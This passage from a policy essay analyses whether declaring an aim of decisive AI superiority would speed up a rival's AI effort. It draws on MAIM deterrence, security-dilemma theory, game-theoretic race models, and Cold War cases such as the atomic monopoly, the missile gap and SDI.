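Katzke and Futerman warn that a rival might attack a superintelligence project before it was finished. MAIM uses that danger as a deterrent. Each side knows that the other would try to disable such a project, so neither attempts one. A vastly more powerful AI would threaten other states' survival whether or not its makers kept control of it, so the prospect of a large disadvantage is enough to trigger sabotage, even before an attack or a finished superintelligence.

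*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how sabotage might escalate. A state could begin with cyberattacks or by corrupting a rival's models, and in extreme cases destroy data centres or the factories that supply their chips. Physical attacks are a last resort in the original proposal. If deterrence works, none of this happens, because governments keep their own companies away from provocative projects. *Against racing to AGI* notes that both sides would then slow down, which is what Amodei wants from a treaty.

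MAIM is a direct argument against the "Manhattan Project-like program" that the congressional commission had recommended four months earlier. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect that such a project would typically end in extreme escalation. In one of their examples, the United States escapes sabotage, outpaces China and keeps control of its self-improving AI. But it never obtains superintelligence or a superweapon, so it has alarmed a nuclear power without gaining the means to protect itself.

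A public announcement makes this danger worse. Without one, China might detect a very large project but would have to guess its purpose. If the government had already said that it wanted dominance, Chinese officials who favoured sabotage could make their case more easily. MAIM also requires some public or private threats, since a state cannot deter a rival that doesn't know what it will do. But the state making those threats is telling its rival that a bid for monopoly will fail, which gives the rival no reason to fear such a bid.

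### When a state would attack

The name deliberately recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side could destroy the other even after being attacked. The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because a nuclear power has to respond only if somebody launches missiles, which is unmistakable. Under MAIM, a state has to decide when a rival's ordinary progress has become an intolerable threat, perhaps from ambiguous evidence about how much research the rival has automated. It then has to strike a country that has not attacked anyone.

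Before doing so, its leaders would have to believe all of the following:

- The rival is close to an AI that will give it a decisive lead.
- Diplomacy and faster work at home will not prevent this.
- An attack will delay the project for long enough to matter.
- The rival's retaliation will do less harm than letting the project finish.

Governments will rarely be confident that all four conditions are met. An attack on data centres might gain only months if copies of the model survive elsewhere. If the rival has nuclear weapons, the last condition is very hard to meet unless the rival's AI seems to threaten national survival. This supports Rendall and colleagues' doubt that either country would go to war over a project that looked harmless. Cyberattacks are easier to imagine, because they cost less and the attacker can deny them.

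States have sabotaged weapons programmes before, but not in this kind of standoff. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* cites Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear work and American cyber operations against the nuclear programmes of North Korea and, with Israel, Iran. In each case the saboteurs were already at war with the target or much stronger than it, and North Korea built nuclear weapons anyway. These examples show that states will go to great lengths to stop a dangerous project, but not that two nuclear powers can use the threat of sabotage to restrain each other for years.

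Deterrence could also fail as defences improve. *Against racing to AGI* warns that AI may make surveillance good enough to prevent covert sabotage. If companies also learned to resist cyberattacks, a state could stop a rival only with missiles. It would have to choose between doing nothing and risking a major war, and the rival might well bet that it would do nothing.

Bauschard raises a related danger, citing a 2025 report by FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine. If Chinese leaders thought that American companies were close to AGI, they might disrupt the American effort, attack American interests or move against Taiwan. Even if Americans regarded a large lead as a safety margin, China would see it as a sign that its time to act was running out. Export controls could add to this risk, because a China that cannot buy Taiwan's best chips would lose less if a war destroyed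 the factories that make them.

### How the plans fit together

| Plan | Lead sought | Offer to the rival | Message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's pacing essays | A lasting one, with part of it spent on safety | Joint work on safety, but no advanced chips | America wants to stay ahead and to slow down |
| Goldstein and Salib | None that leaves China permanently second | An end to throttling in return for pacing | A threat, with terms for lifting it |
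| Lifland | Enough to avoid losing if talks fail | A negotiated slowdown, after an American pause | America is serious about stopping |
| *Superintelligence Strategy* | None large enough to threaten a rival's survival | No sabotage if the rival makes no bid for dominance | Any such bid will meet with sabotage |

Some of these plans combine easily. Washington could adopt waiting periods now and bargain with its chip controls later. Amodei's plan and MAIM are much harder to combine. Amodei wants American companies to guard their models better so that China cannot steal them. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, MAIM is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and can sabotage it. Security improvements that protected the American lead would also make Chinese sabotage less likely to succeed and leave Beijing less certain about what it needed to stop.

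## How a declared aim could speed up a rival

Most of these plans depend on a guess about how China would react to a country that says it wants a decisive lead. Political scientists were arguing about this sort of question long before AI. Some think that threats frighten a rival into arming, while others think that restraint tempts it to push further.

### The security dilemma

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives the classic account of the security dilemma. People can put bars on their windows without threatening their neighbours, but states can rarely protect themselves without threatening other states. Between the world wars, Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and that navy could also raid any coast and cut off any colony. Ramsay MacDonald, the British prime minister, assured the Japanese that nobody wanted Japan to be insecure.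 He may well have meant it, but the navy could threaten Japan regardless of his intentions.

The dilemma is worst when outsiders cannot tell defensive capabilities from offensive ones. Frontier AI is a clear example, because a model that finds weaknesses in software can help repair or exploit them. Bauschard thinks anyone who talks about a lead should say whether it is offensive or defensive. A coalition that sought a lead in cyber defence would probably alarm China less than one that sought a lead in everything.

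Jervis thinks the fear of being exploited is the main driver of the dilemma. A state that could survive being exploited can wait to see what its rival does, while a vulnerable one has to react to the first ambiguous sign of danger. The worst outcome is a loss of sovereignty, and a state fears it more when the rival's ideology is very different from its own. A state can also make itself safe by becoming much more powerful than the others, as it would with a decisive lead, but Jervis points out that this also puts it in a position to exploit them, so they arm.

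Leaders often fail to see how they look to their rivals. In 1949 the American secretary of state, Dean Acheson, told senators that the NATO treaty was aimed only at aggressors. Any nation that felt targeted, he said, should remember the Biblical line about the guilty fleeing when nobody pursues them. On this reasoning, a rival that objects proves its own bad intentions. Supporters of a democratic lead who regard it as purely defensive can easily misread Beijing's protests in the same way.

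The security dilemma does not explain every rivalry. It applies most clearly when both sides mainly want to be safe, and some states want more than that. In *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis*, the historian Francis Gavin recalls his surprise on realising that Jervis did not think the dilemma had caused the Cold War. If China's leaders want to dominate AI for their own reasons, the United States would not change their minds by saying less about its aims.

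### Spirals and deterrence

MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. The "Deterrence Model"*, a handout for a course on American foreign policy, summarises two models of how conflicts start that Jervis set out in a 1976 book. In the spiral model, a state threatens or punishes another, expecting it to behave better. The other state becomes angry or frightened and behaves worse. The first state decides it was too mild and punishes more, and two countries with only minor differences can end up at war.

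In the deterrence model, the mistake is to make concessions. The other state concludes that pressure works and demands more. When the state that made the concessions finally stands firm, the other doesn't believe the warning, goes too far and starts a war.

The spiral and deterrence models predict opposite responses from China if a coalition announces that it wants a decisive lead. If the spiral model is right, China will put more money and chips into frontier AI, hide more of its work, and treat proposals for a slowdown as attempts to hold it back. The coalition will then cite this response as proof that it was right to race. If the deterrence model is right, China will see that the coalition is serious, decide that the contest is too expensive to win, and scale back or negotiate. Under this model, silence or generous chip sales would look like weakness and encourage China to compete.

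Even someone who accepts the deterrence model has reason to doubt that announcing the aim would help. A rival can avoid the punishment in a deterrent threat by not doing a particular thing, as in "If you invade Taiwan, we will cut off your chips." A plan to gain a decisive lead over China gives it no such option, because China would end up at America's mercy however well it behaved. The entente strategy's offer of benefits partly solves this problem, but the dominance policy has no equivalent for China.

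Supporters of a lead may also be too confident that a rival will give in. One explanation for spirals is that governments expect other states to side with a threatening power, when states more often resist it. Aschenbrenner expects China to accept a deal once it knows it cannot win, but a government that sees defeat coming may instead try harder.

The handout suggests several questions for deciding which model fits:

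- Is the other state an aggressor, and does it see itself as one?
- Are its claims legitimate, and does it believe they are?
- How strong is it?
- Would the things it wants make it better able to take more later?

The answers to the last two questions favour firmness towards China. A strong state is more likely to think it won a concession by pressure, and advanced chips would help China build AI that would increase its bargaining power. The first two questions are harder. Chinese leaders presumably believe that their country is entitled to build advanced AI, and standing firm is riskier against a state that thinks its claims are legitimate, even if they are not.

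Mistakes in either direction can be disastrous. Jervis writes that British leaders in the 1930s treated Hitler as a man with limited and legitimate grievances, partly because of their views about how the First World War had started.

Better communication can slow a spiral that comes from misunderstanding. Another set of MIT OpenCourseWare course notes reserves the term "spiral model" for such cases and distinguishes them from "tragic" spirals, which come from real competition for security. A bid for a decisive lead looks more like the tragic kind, because Chinese officials would be right if they concluded that America wanted the power to impose terms on them.

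### What a rival learns from an announcement

The most obvious effect of an announcement is to reveal intentions. A declared aim of dominance rules out more innocent explanations for a large AI programme, such as curing cancer or selling software. This matters less if the rival's planners already assumed that America wants supremacy. The declaration is also less convincing if the speaker has no power to act on it, as with a company executive, or if the government's conduct contradicts it, as the H200 sales did.

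An announcement can also persuade a rival that AI is worth fighting over, even if the rival trusts the speaker's motives. When AI developers say that whoever gets the technology first will be able to impose terms on everyone else, a government that had seen AI as a way to run its factories better may reconsider. This would most affect a government that was not yet racing, which is how Ó hÉigeartaigh describes Beijing. The effect has probably shrunk since 2024, because anyone can now see what the best models do without relying on American essays.

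A foreign threat is also useful to people inside the rival's government and industry who already want more money for AI. Rendall and colleagues compare American technology companies to past interest groups that had privileged information and gained from exaggerating foreign threats. Chinese chipmakers and generals have similar motives. They can benefit even if China's leaders doubt the threat, because a hostile quotation also makes it harder for anyone else to argue for restraint. The Chinese conference participant who complained to Samm Sacks about the first line of the Action Plan was describing this problem. This effect depends on publicity more than the others do, since a lobbyist cannot quote an unpublished plan.

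Finally, announcements usually come with measures that the rival would notice anyway. If China builds more chip factories after an American speech, it may be reacting to the export controls that came with it, and would have built them without the speech. To separate the effect of talk from the effect of measures, a researcher would need cases of talk without new measures, cases of measures without much talk, or Chinese decision-makers' explanations of why they acted. Talk can still change how a rival sees a measure. China might accept a chip ban that Washington justified as keeping chips out of weapons, but the same ban looks more threatening as part of a plan for dominance.

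Racing in secret is also risky, because a rival that discovers the programme learns that its opponent wanted an advantage and tried to hide that aim.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma

People who think a race is unavoidable often describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. If they are right, an announcement hardly matters, because China would race anyway. If the race is instead a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to cooperate if it expects the other to, an announcement could matter a great deal.

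*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by the RAND researchers Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models both games. Two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risks. The country that reaches AGI first receives a payoff A, and the other receives a smaller payoff B. If they choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both lose c, which stands for the risk of catastrophes such as loss of control or war.

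The model uses letters, so the numbers here are only illustrative. Suppose that coming first is worth 16 and coming second is worth 8, and that a cautious country facing an accelerating one has a one-in-four chance of winning. If the cost of acceleration is 1, the payoffs are as follows, with America's first in each pair:

| | China is cautious | China accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **America is cautious** | 12, 12 | 9, 13 |
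| **America accelerates** | 13, 9 | 11, 11 |

China does better by accelerating if America is cautious (13 rather than 12) and also if America accelerates (11 rather than 9). The same is true for America. In this prisoner's dilemma, both therefore accelerate and get 11, although both would get 12 if both were cautious.

Now suppose that acceleration is more dangerous and costs 3:

| | China is cautious | China accelerates |
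|---|---|---|
| **America is cautious** | 12, 12 | 7, 11 |
| **America accelerates** | 11, 7 | 9, 9 |

If America is cautious, China now prefers to be cautious too, but if China expects America to accelerate, it still does better by accelerating. This is a trust dilemma, with two stable outcomes in which both countries are cautious or both accelerate. Jervis describes the same game using Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, but who may each chase a rabbit for fear that another hunter will.

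The game is a prisoner's dilemma when (0.5 − x)(A − B), a country's gain from accelerating alone, is greater than c, the loss from the danger. In the example, accelerating raises a country's chance of coming first by 25 percentage points, and coming first is worth 8 more than coming second, so the gain is 2. Both countries race if the loss is less than 2, but if it is greater, they can cooperate, provided they trust each other. A smaller prize for winning, a better outcome for the loser, or a smaller advantage from cutting corners can also turn the prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma.

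In the trust dilemma, an announcement can start a race without changing what anybody wants. With the payoffs in the second table, China should be cautious only if it thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that America will be. If an American speech lowers China's confidence from 75 percent to 50 percent, China should accelerate. Jervis makes the same point about the stag hunt. A hunter who says he suspects the others makes them more likely to expect him to desert, and so more likely to desert themselves.

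An announcement can also set off a race by making defeat look worse to one side, which changes that side's payoffs. Suppose American leaders say they will use their lead to impose terms, and Chinese leaders now think coming second is worth only 2. China would then get 9 if both countries were cautious but 9.5 if it accelerated alone, so it would accelerate whatever America did. America's own payoffs haven't changed, but it now expects China to accelerate, so it accelerates too.

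This last example goes further than the RAND model, which assumes both countries have the same payoffs and perceive them the same way. Abraham and colleagues list unequal payoffs and differing perceptions as possible extensions.

A promise to share the benefits has the opposite effect, because it makes second place more attractive. In the first table, raising the value of second place from 8 to 13 would turn the prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma, if China believed the promise. Warnings about safety also help, because they lead each country to expect more harm from accelerating. In his pacing essays, Amodei gives China a reason for caution when he writes that the technology is extremely dangerous, but also a reason to hurry when he writes that it could bring military domination.

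Several writers doubt that the real contest is a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman call it a trust dilemma because they think a race is so dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* begins with a prisoner's dilemma in which racing alone scores 4 and mutual restraint scores 3. It then lowers the score for racing alone to 3 because a decisive lead may be unattainable, which makes racing alone no better than mutual restraint. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that cooperation may become possible once a model includes existential risks that build up over time. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* rejects the label in its title. These papers don't settle which game the two governments are playing, because that depends on how much their leaders fear AI itself and how much they fear each other.

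Planners sometimes overlook the cooperative outcome. Jervis cites a 1903 British army memo about building railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memo covered what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did, and it favoured building. It never mentioned the possibility that neither would build. Treating AI as a choice between winning and losing a race likewise leaves out the possibility that neither side races.

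Jervis advises a state that wants cooperation to play down what it would gain by exploiting the other side and to emphasise how much both would lose from a breakdown. Talk of an "eternal 1991" does the reverse. But he also warns against seeming too keen, because a rival that thinks the state has no choice but to cooperate can demand more in return.

The RAND researchers also consider a version in which countries repeatedly choose their pace, and AGI might arrive in any round. Caution then has to benefit countries somewhat more than acceleration in the years before AGI, to offset the temptation to accelerate and get AGI first. With the payoffs in the first table, the yearly benefit of caution has to be at least 0.11 if AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving each year, and at least 1 if the chance is 50 percent. A leader who announces that AGI is only a year or two away therefore makes cooperation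 harder, even without mentioning dominance.

### How hostility uses up a lead

Supporters of a lead say it gives the leader time to be careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model in which this is true, but hostility can cancel the benefit.

Each team has a fixed level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. If the winner's safety is 0.7, there is a 70 percent chance that the AI works as intended and a 30 percent chance of disaster.

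A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 minus its enmity, e, if another team's AI succeeds. A team doesn't mind who wins when its enmity is 0, but regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster when its enmity is 1.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by D. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without tempting the follower to overtake it by cutting corners. The highest safety level it can choose is D/e, up to a maximum of 1.

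With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.4, the leader's safety is 0.5. If the follower accepts defeat, the leader's AI has a 50 percent chance of working, which would be worth 0.6 to the follower, so the follower's expected value is 0.3. To win, the follower would have to reduce its own safety to 0.3, which would also give it an expected value of 0.3, so it gains nothing by trying. If the leader were any safer, the follower would try to overtake it.

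| Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 75% |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 50% |

A lead does make the leader safer, as Aschenbrenner and Amodei argue. But if campaigning for a lead makes the rival twice as hostile, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 75 percent, and the leader has to double its lead to bring the chance back to 50 percent.

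The model gives every team the same enmity, but this calculation depends on how the follower feels about losing. A coalition that says it will use its lead to impose terms gives the follower good reason to mind losing more, while a believable promise to share the benefits gives it reason to mind less. The numbers don't measure anything in the real world, and nobody knows how to quantify China's enmity. They do show that the same gain in safety can come from a longer lead or a less hostile rival.

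Armstrong and colleagues also found that knowing more about capabilities can make a race more dangerous. They modeled two teams with maximum enmity and capabilities anywhere from 0 to 2. If neither team knows its own capability, both choose complete safety. If each knows only its own, the average chance of disaster is 33 percent. If both know both capabilities, it rises to 42 percent, because a team that knows its rival is close behind has more reason to take risks. Full information can be safer than private information when enmity is low and the race depends more on risk-taking than on skill. But between bitter rivals, boasting about progress could do harm even if nobody mentions dominance. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust an agreement would need.

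More competitors raise the risk of disaster when everybody's capabilities are known. In the same example, adding a third team raises the average chance of disaster from 42 to 53 percent. An announcement meant for China could therefore increase that risk if it persuaded another country to start a frontier programme.

### How much a rival might speed up

Teams in *Racing to the Precipice* can cut corners but cannot invest more, so the model does not show whether an announcement would speed up a rival. Lewis Fry Richardson, a physicist who studied the causes of war, developed equations for arms races that can illustrate how an announcement might do so.

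In Richardson's model, a country's effort rises in response to its rival's effort and falls as its own becomes a burden. Grievances and ambitions also push it to arm by a fixed amount, regardless of what the rival does. Suppose each year a country changes its effort by 0.3 times its rival's effort, minus 0.5 times its own, plus 1. If both countries are at 5, the change is 1.5 minus 2.5 plus 1, which is zero, so both stay there.

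Now suppose that America announces that it wants a decisive lead, and China's grievance rises from 1 to 1.5. If American effort stayed at 5, Chinese effort would rise to 6. But each country responds to the other's increases, and they eventually settle at about 6.6 for China and 5.9 for America, so America is working harder than before but has fallen behind China.

In this example America has only talked. The equations can also separate seeking a lead from announcing it, if America's own ambition rises from 1 to 1.5:

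| What America does | American effort | Chinese effort |
|---|---|---|
| Neither seeks nor announces a lead | 5 | 5 |
| Announces a lead without seeking one | 5.9 | 6.6 |
| Seeks a lead quietly | 6.6 | 5.9 |
| Seeks a lead and announces it | 7.5 | 7.5 |

Racing quietly also provokes China, which can see part of what America is doing, but America stays ahead. If America also announces its aim, both countries end up working 50% harder than at the start, and neither has a lead. They tie exactly because the example assumes equal increases. If the announcement had provoked China less, America would have kept some of its lead.

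The size of the effect depends heavily on how strongly each country reacts to the other, so a few harsh words could do much more damage between nervous rivals than between relaxed ones. If the reaction is 0.45 instead of 0.3, both countries' effort starts at 20, and the same increase in China's grievance adds more than 5 to its effort rather than 1.6. If the reaction is stronger than the restraint, effort grows without limit.

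Supporters of deterrence would object to the assumption that China increases its effort in response to American effort. They think a large enough American effort would discourage China, which would make the reaction negative. The equations can represent either belief but cannot show which is true.

Both models also leave out negotiations, sabotage and disagreement within a government, and neither lets a country learn that it has misjudged its rival. Richardson's has no finish line and no accidents, while *Racing to the Precipice* has both but allows only one round. Richardson's also assumes that a country can always increase its effort. China may want to do much more but be unable to buy the chips, in which case an announcement could make it far more determined without speeding up its AI progress much.

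## What earlier public bids for military superiority provoked

The Cold War offers some evidence on how strongly a rival reacts, because historians can now read many Soviet records and compare what Soviet leaders said with what they ordered. The United States had a monopoly on atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949. The Soviet Union later boasted of a lead in missiles that it did not have, and in 1983 the United States announced a shield against nuclear missiles.

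### The atomic monopoly

In October 1941, Soviet spies sent Moscow a British report that an atomic bomb was feasible. The Soviet government did nothing with it, partly because the German army was advancing on Moscow and partly because Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected a trick. Stalin authorised research in September 1942, but the project stayed small. The historian David Holloway estimates in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018) that it employed about 1,000 people or fewer in early 1945. That May, its leaders asked for only 400 more people at the main laboratory. By then Soviet spies had supplied key details of the American plutonium bomb. Stalin therefore knew that the United States was secretly building one, but he still did not make his own project a priority.

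The Americans bombed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945, and two weeks later Stalin ordered a crash programme to build an atomic bomb. His decree, in the Wilson Center's *Soviet State Defense Committee Edict No. GKO-9887ss/op* (1945), put Beria in charge of a special committee, sent geologists to look for uranium and told the intelligence services to find out more about atomic bombs. The war had killed 26 or 27 million Soviet people and wrecked the west of the country, yet by 1951 the project involved more than 600,000 people. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

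The bomb itself prompted Stalin's order, and American statements had little to do with it. President Truman called the bomb a "sacred trust" that Americans would hold until the world could outlaw it, according to Time's *The Presidency*, but he gave that speech in October 1945, two months after the order. The end of the war in Europe had also freed people and money, but the modest request in May suggests that this alone would not have produced a crash programme.

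Some scientists, notably the Danish physicist Niels Bohr, wanted the Allies to tell Stalin about the bomb early and propose joint control. Holloway used to agree with Bohr but changed his mind while writing his history of the Soviet project. He thinks Stalin would have wanted his own bomb anyway, though a frank conversation might have left less bitterness.

### The Baruch Plan

The United States tried something like the entente strategy in June 1946, when Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. An international authority would own or manage all dangerous atomic work and control the world's uranium. No country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for breaking the rules. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only once the controls were working. Baruch said a country needed "more than words to reassure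 it" before it gave up "winning weapons" (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946).

The order of these steps favoured the United States. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, point out that a survey of Soviet resources came first. The Americans could then have withdrawn, knowing where the Soviet uranium was and still holding their bombs. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, complained that the plan required the Soviet Union to show its only two cards, its scientific progress and its uranium, before the Americans decided whether to go on playing.

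Within days, the Soviet Union proposed the reverse order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, and the veto would stay. According to the Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, Soviet negotiators argued that talks could not be fair while the United States could use its monopoly to coerce others. Stalin made a partial concession in November, when he approved a proposal for permanent international inspection, though under the Security Council, where he had a veto. In December the commission endorsed the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the threat of a Soviet veto in the Security Council ended its chances.

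Better terms would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan. Stalin had started his crash programme to build a bomb ten months before Baruch presented it. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, by Holloway, quotes Andrei Gromyko, who led the Soviet side in the commission, saying forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", because American support was weak too. Many American officials expected the monopoly to last for many years and saw little reason to compromise. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American project, claimed in December 1945 that the United States controlled about 90 percent of the world's uranium and thorium, but the next year the Soviet Union found large uranium deposits in its zone of Germany. Two of the US government's scientific advisers had warned in 1944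 that others could catch up within four years, and the Soviet Union did so four years after Hiroshima.

The atomic monopoly also gave Washington very little leverage. Stalin thought the Americans would keep threatening him if he looked frightened, so he was deliberately stubborn. He told a journalist in 1946 that atomic bombs were for frightening people with weak nerves. He could take this line because the United States was demobilising and he did not expect it to attack. Some Americans wanted to make the threat real. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed an ultimatum that the United States would bomb Soviet atomic facilities unless Moscow accepted the Baruch Plan. Several generals favoured a preventive attack, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted to threaten war. The government never issued the ultimatum.

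Aschenbrenner expects China to accept a deal once it knows it cannot win. Stalin, by contrast, expected to catch up, and did. The Baruch Plan is therefore good evidence of how a rival responds to a lead it thinks is temporary, but not of how it responds to one it thinks is permanent.

### The hydrogen bomb

An announcement had a much clearer effect soon after the monopoly ended. In the summer of 1949, Soviet physicists recommended going ahead with a hydrogen bomb, which would be far more powerful than an atomic bomb. Beria was busy with the first atomic test and did not act on the recommendation. At the end of January 1950, Truman announced that the United States would build a hydrogen bomb, and American newspapers put the news on their front pages. Beria immediately asked for draft decrees, and Stalin signed two within about four weeks. Beria wrote in his covering letter that the weapon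 would be difficult and expensive to build, but that the Soviet Union needed it because the enemy was going to have it.

No hydrogen bomb existed at the time, but the newspaper story hurried Soviet officials more than the American test in November 1952 did. That bomb had a yield of ten megatons, but Soviet officials did not know how powerful it was and were not even sure what kind of bomb it had been. Holloway told the Atomic Heritage Foundation that they paid the test only limited attention.

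American silence might not have prevented a Soviet hydrogen bomb. A review of Holloway's book in The Independent concludes that Soviet research was advancing "under its own momentum", and Moscow had set up two groups to study designs in 1948. Beria might have turned to the recommendation in 1950 anyway, since the atomic test was complete. Truman's announcement probably affected how soon the work became a priority, and perhaps how much money it got.

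### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile, and two months later it launched Sputnik, the first satellite. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged the belief that his country was far ahead. The journalist Fred Kaplan said at a panel recorded in the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy* that American intelligence had estimated the Soviet Union would have about 200 such missiles by 1961, but it turned out to have four.

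Khrushchev was bluffing because he was behind. At the same event, the historian Tim Naftali said Soviet records show leaders who feared an American attack and were not planning one themselves. In late 1959 Khrushchev decided the Soviet Union was spending too much on its armed forces, so he cut conventional forces and relied on missiles that would take years to develop. Meanwhile, he boasted to hide his weakness. A spy in the Pentagon let him read the American estimates, so he knew how well the bluff was working.

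Americans believed Khrushchev's boasts about Soviet missiles, and the boasts backfired. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA study by Bird and Bird, reports that the United States started or sped up about a dozen strategic attack programmes at the same time. In September 1961, a US intelligence estimate published by the Office of the Historian, *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61*, reported the first definite identification of Soviet missile sites, and the supposed missile gap disappeared. The American build-up continued anyway, and by 1967 the United States had deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles, its main land-based type.

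Khrushchev's boasts were only part of the cause. The missile test and Sputnik were real achievements, and Soviet secrecy made it hard to tell how much military capability they reflected. The US Air Force wanted more missiles, which gave it a reason to believe the high estimates, and John F. Kennedy made the gap a theme of his presidential campaign. American officials had also feared a large Soviet bomber force a few years earlier. When CIA analysts showed that this force did not exist, Kaplan says, many people shifted their fears to missiles. The boasts confirmed what these people already believed and made it very hard for any president to say that the Soviet Union was bluffing.

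The Kennedy administration then announced that America was ahead. In October 1961 a senior defence official told businessmen in Virginia how many nuclear weapons the United States could deliver. Reeves writes in *Missile Gaps and Other Broken Promises* that the real audience was Khrushchev. Kennedy then promised to do whatever it took "to protect our lead". A year later the Soviet Union secretly put missiles in Cuba, partly, many historians believe, to make up for its weakness. After Khrushchev had to withdraw them, Moscow decided to match American numbers. Holloway says Soviet leaders had no particular military need for so many weapons but believed the Americans would not otherwise treat them as equals. By mid-1964 American intelligence put the Soviet force at 205 to 235 launchers, according to another estimate published by the Office of the Historian, and the force kept growing for years.

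### The Strategic Defense Initiative

On 23 March 1983 President Reagan announced a research programme that aimed to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The Strategic Defense Initiative, or SDI, would look for ways to shoot missiles down, including from space. Reagan presented it as purely defensive, but Soviet leaders saw that a country with a shield could strike first and then stop the few missiles its victim had left. Within four days the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, said the aim was to disarm his country.

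SDI comes close to testing the effect of an announcement alone, since the United States had none of the planned weapons in 1983 and never deployed the shield. The Soviet response was expensive but did not copy the American plan. In 1985 the Soviet government approved a large package of research on missile defence and space weapons, including projects begun before Reagan's speech. One of these produced a prototype laser weapon platform, which was launched in May 1987 but failed to reach orbit. Scientists such as Yevgeny Velikhov advised against building a matching shield, because decoys, extra warheads and faster missiles could defeat an American one for much less money. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Soviet nuclear forces, used official Soviet documents in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* (2017) to show that Moscow quickly settled on such countermeasures and kept investing in missiles.

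People still disagree about what SDI did to arms control. At Reykjavik in October 1986, Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev came close to agreeing on enormous cuts in nuclear weapons. Gorbachev insisted that SDI be confined to the laboratory for ten years, Reagan refused, and the meeting ended without a deal. Reagan had offered to share the technology, but Gorbachev replied that the Americans would not even share dairy equipment. His reply is a reason to doubt that China would believe an American promise to share the benefits of superintelligence, especially while the United States is restricting China's access to chips.

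Podvig concludes that SDI complicated the talks but did not decide their outcome, and the timing supports him. In February 1987 the physicist Andrei Sakharov argued that SDI would never work well enough to matter. That same month Gorbachev stopped making limits on SDI a condition for a treaty on medium-range missiles, and the two countries signed one in December. If fear of SDI had driven the Soviet concessions, they should have shrunk as that fear faded.

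But Gorbachev was afraid of the competition at first. Shortly before Reykjavik he told his advisers that without compromises the Soviet Union would be drawn into an arms race it would lose, because it was already at the limit of its capabilities. Under the deterrence model, a weaker rival should reason this way, and that fear may help explain why he offered so much. SDI could have made him keener to reach a deal but also made the deal harder to conclude. His own outlook mattered at least as much. Andropov and his successor, Konstantin Chernenko, heard the same announcement from Reagan and offered nothing comparable. Gorbachev wanted to spend less on weapons so that he could reform the economy.

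### How AI differs

These cases all involve the same two countries, so they are a small sample, but they suggest that public statements matter most when the rival cannot see the weapons. The bombing of Hiroshima made the atomic bomb's power clear without a speech. But the American hydrogen bomb and the SDI shield did not exist when presidents announced them, and Soviet missile sites were hidden, so the other side had to react largely to what it was told.

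AI companies sell many of their best models, so Chinese engineers can test them. They cannot test a model that a company keeps for its own research or expects to build next year. Predictions about superintelligence may therefore alarm Beijing more than boasts about products.

Zaidi and Dafoe note that governments also controlled and paid for atomic research in the 1940s, whereas private companies do most AI development. When Truman said the United States would build a hydrogen bomb, Soviet leaders could be fairly sure that it would. Chinese officials who read an AI executive's essay have to guess whether the US government agrees with it. Restraint is harder to signal too, because a president who promises to slow down has to make several companies comply.

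AI can also be copied faster than the bomb could. The Soviet Union had detailed information about the American bomb in 1945 but still needed four years to mine uranium, build reactors and produce plutonium. Anthropic's own estimate put Chinese AI only months behind American AI in May 2026. A shortage of chips, the nearest equivalent to uranium, could delay China for longer. Without one, an American lead might disappear before diplomats had agreed on what to negotiate.

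Finally, there is no agreed way to measure AI capability. CIA (1975), an internal history, describes the missile dispute as essentially an information gap, which photographs, intercepted communications and spies closed in late 1961. Satellite photographs of a data centre can help analysts estimate its computing power, but they can't show whether a rival has a better algorithm, so a false belief about a rival's AI could last longer than the belief in a missile gap did. Even an accurate measure might not reassure anyone. Extra warheads add little once a nuclear power can retaliate after any attack, but Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious level at which more AI stops being worth having.

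## Whether China has sped up in response

China's leaders keep their files on AI closed, so outsiders have to judge their reactions from published plans, company spending and a few public remarks. By contrast, historians can follow the Soviet response to Truman's hydrogen bomb announcement almost week by week.

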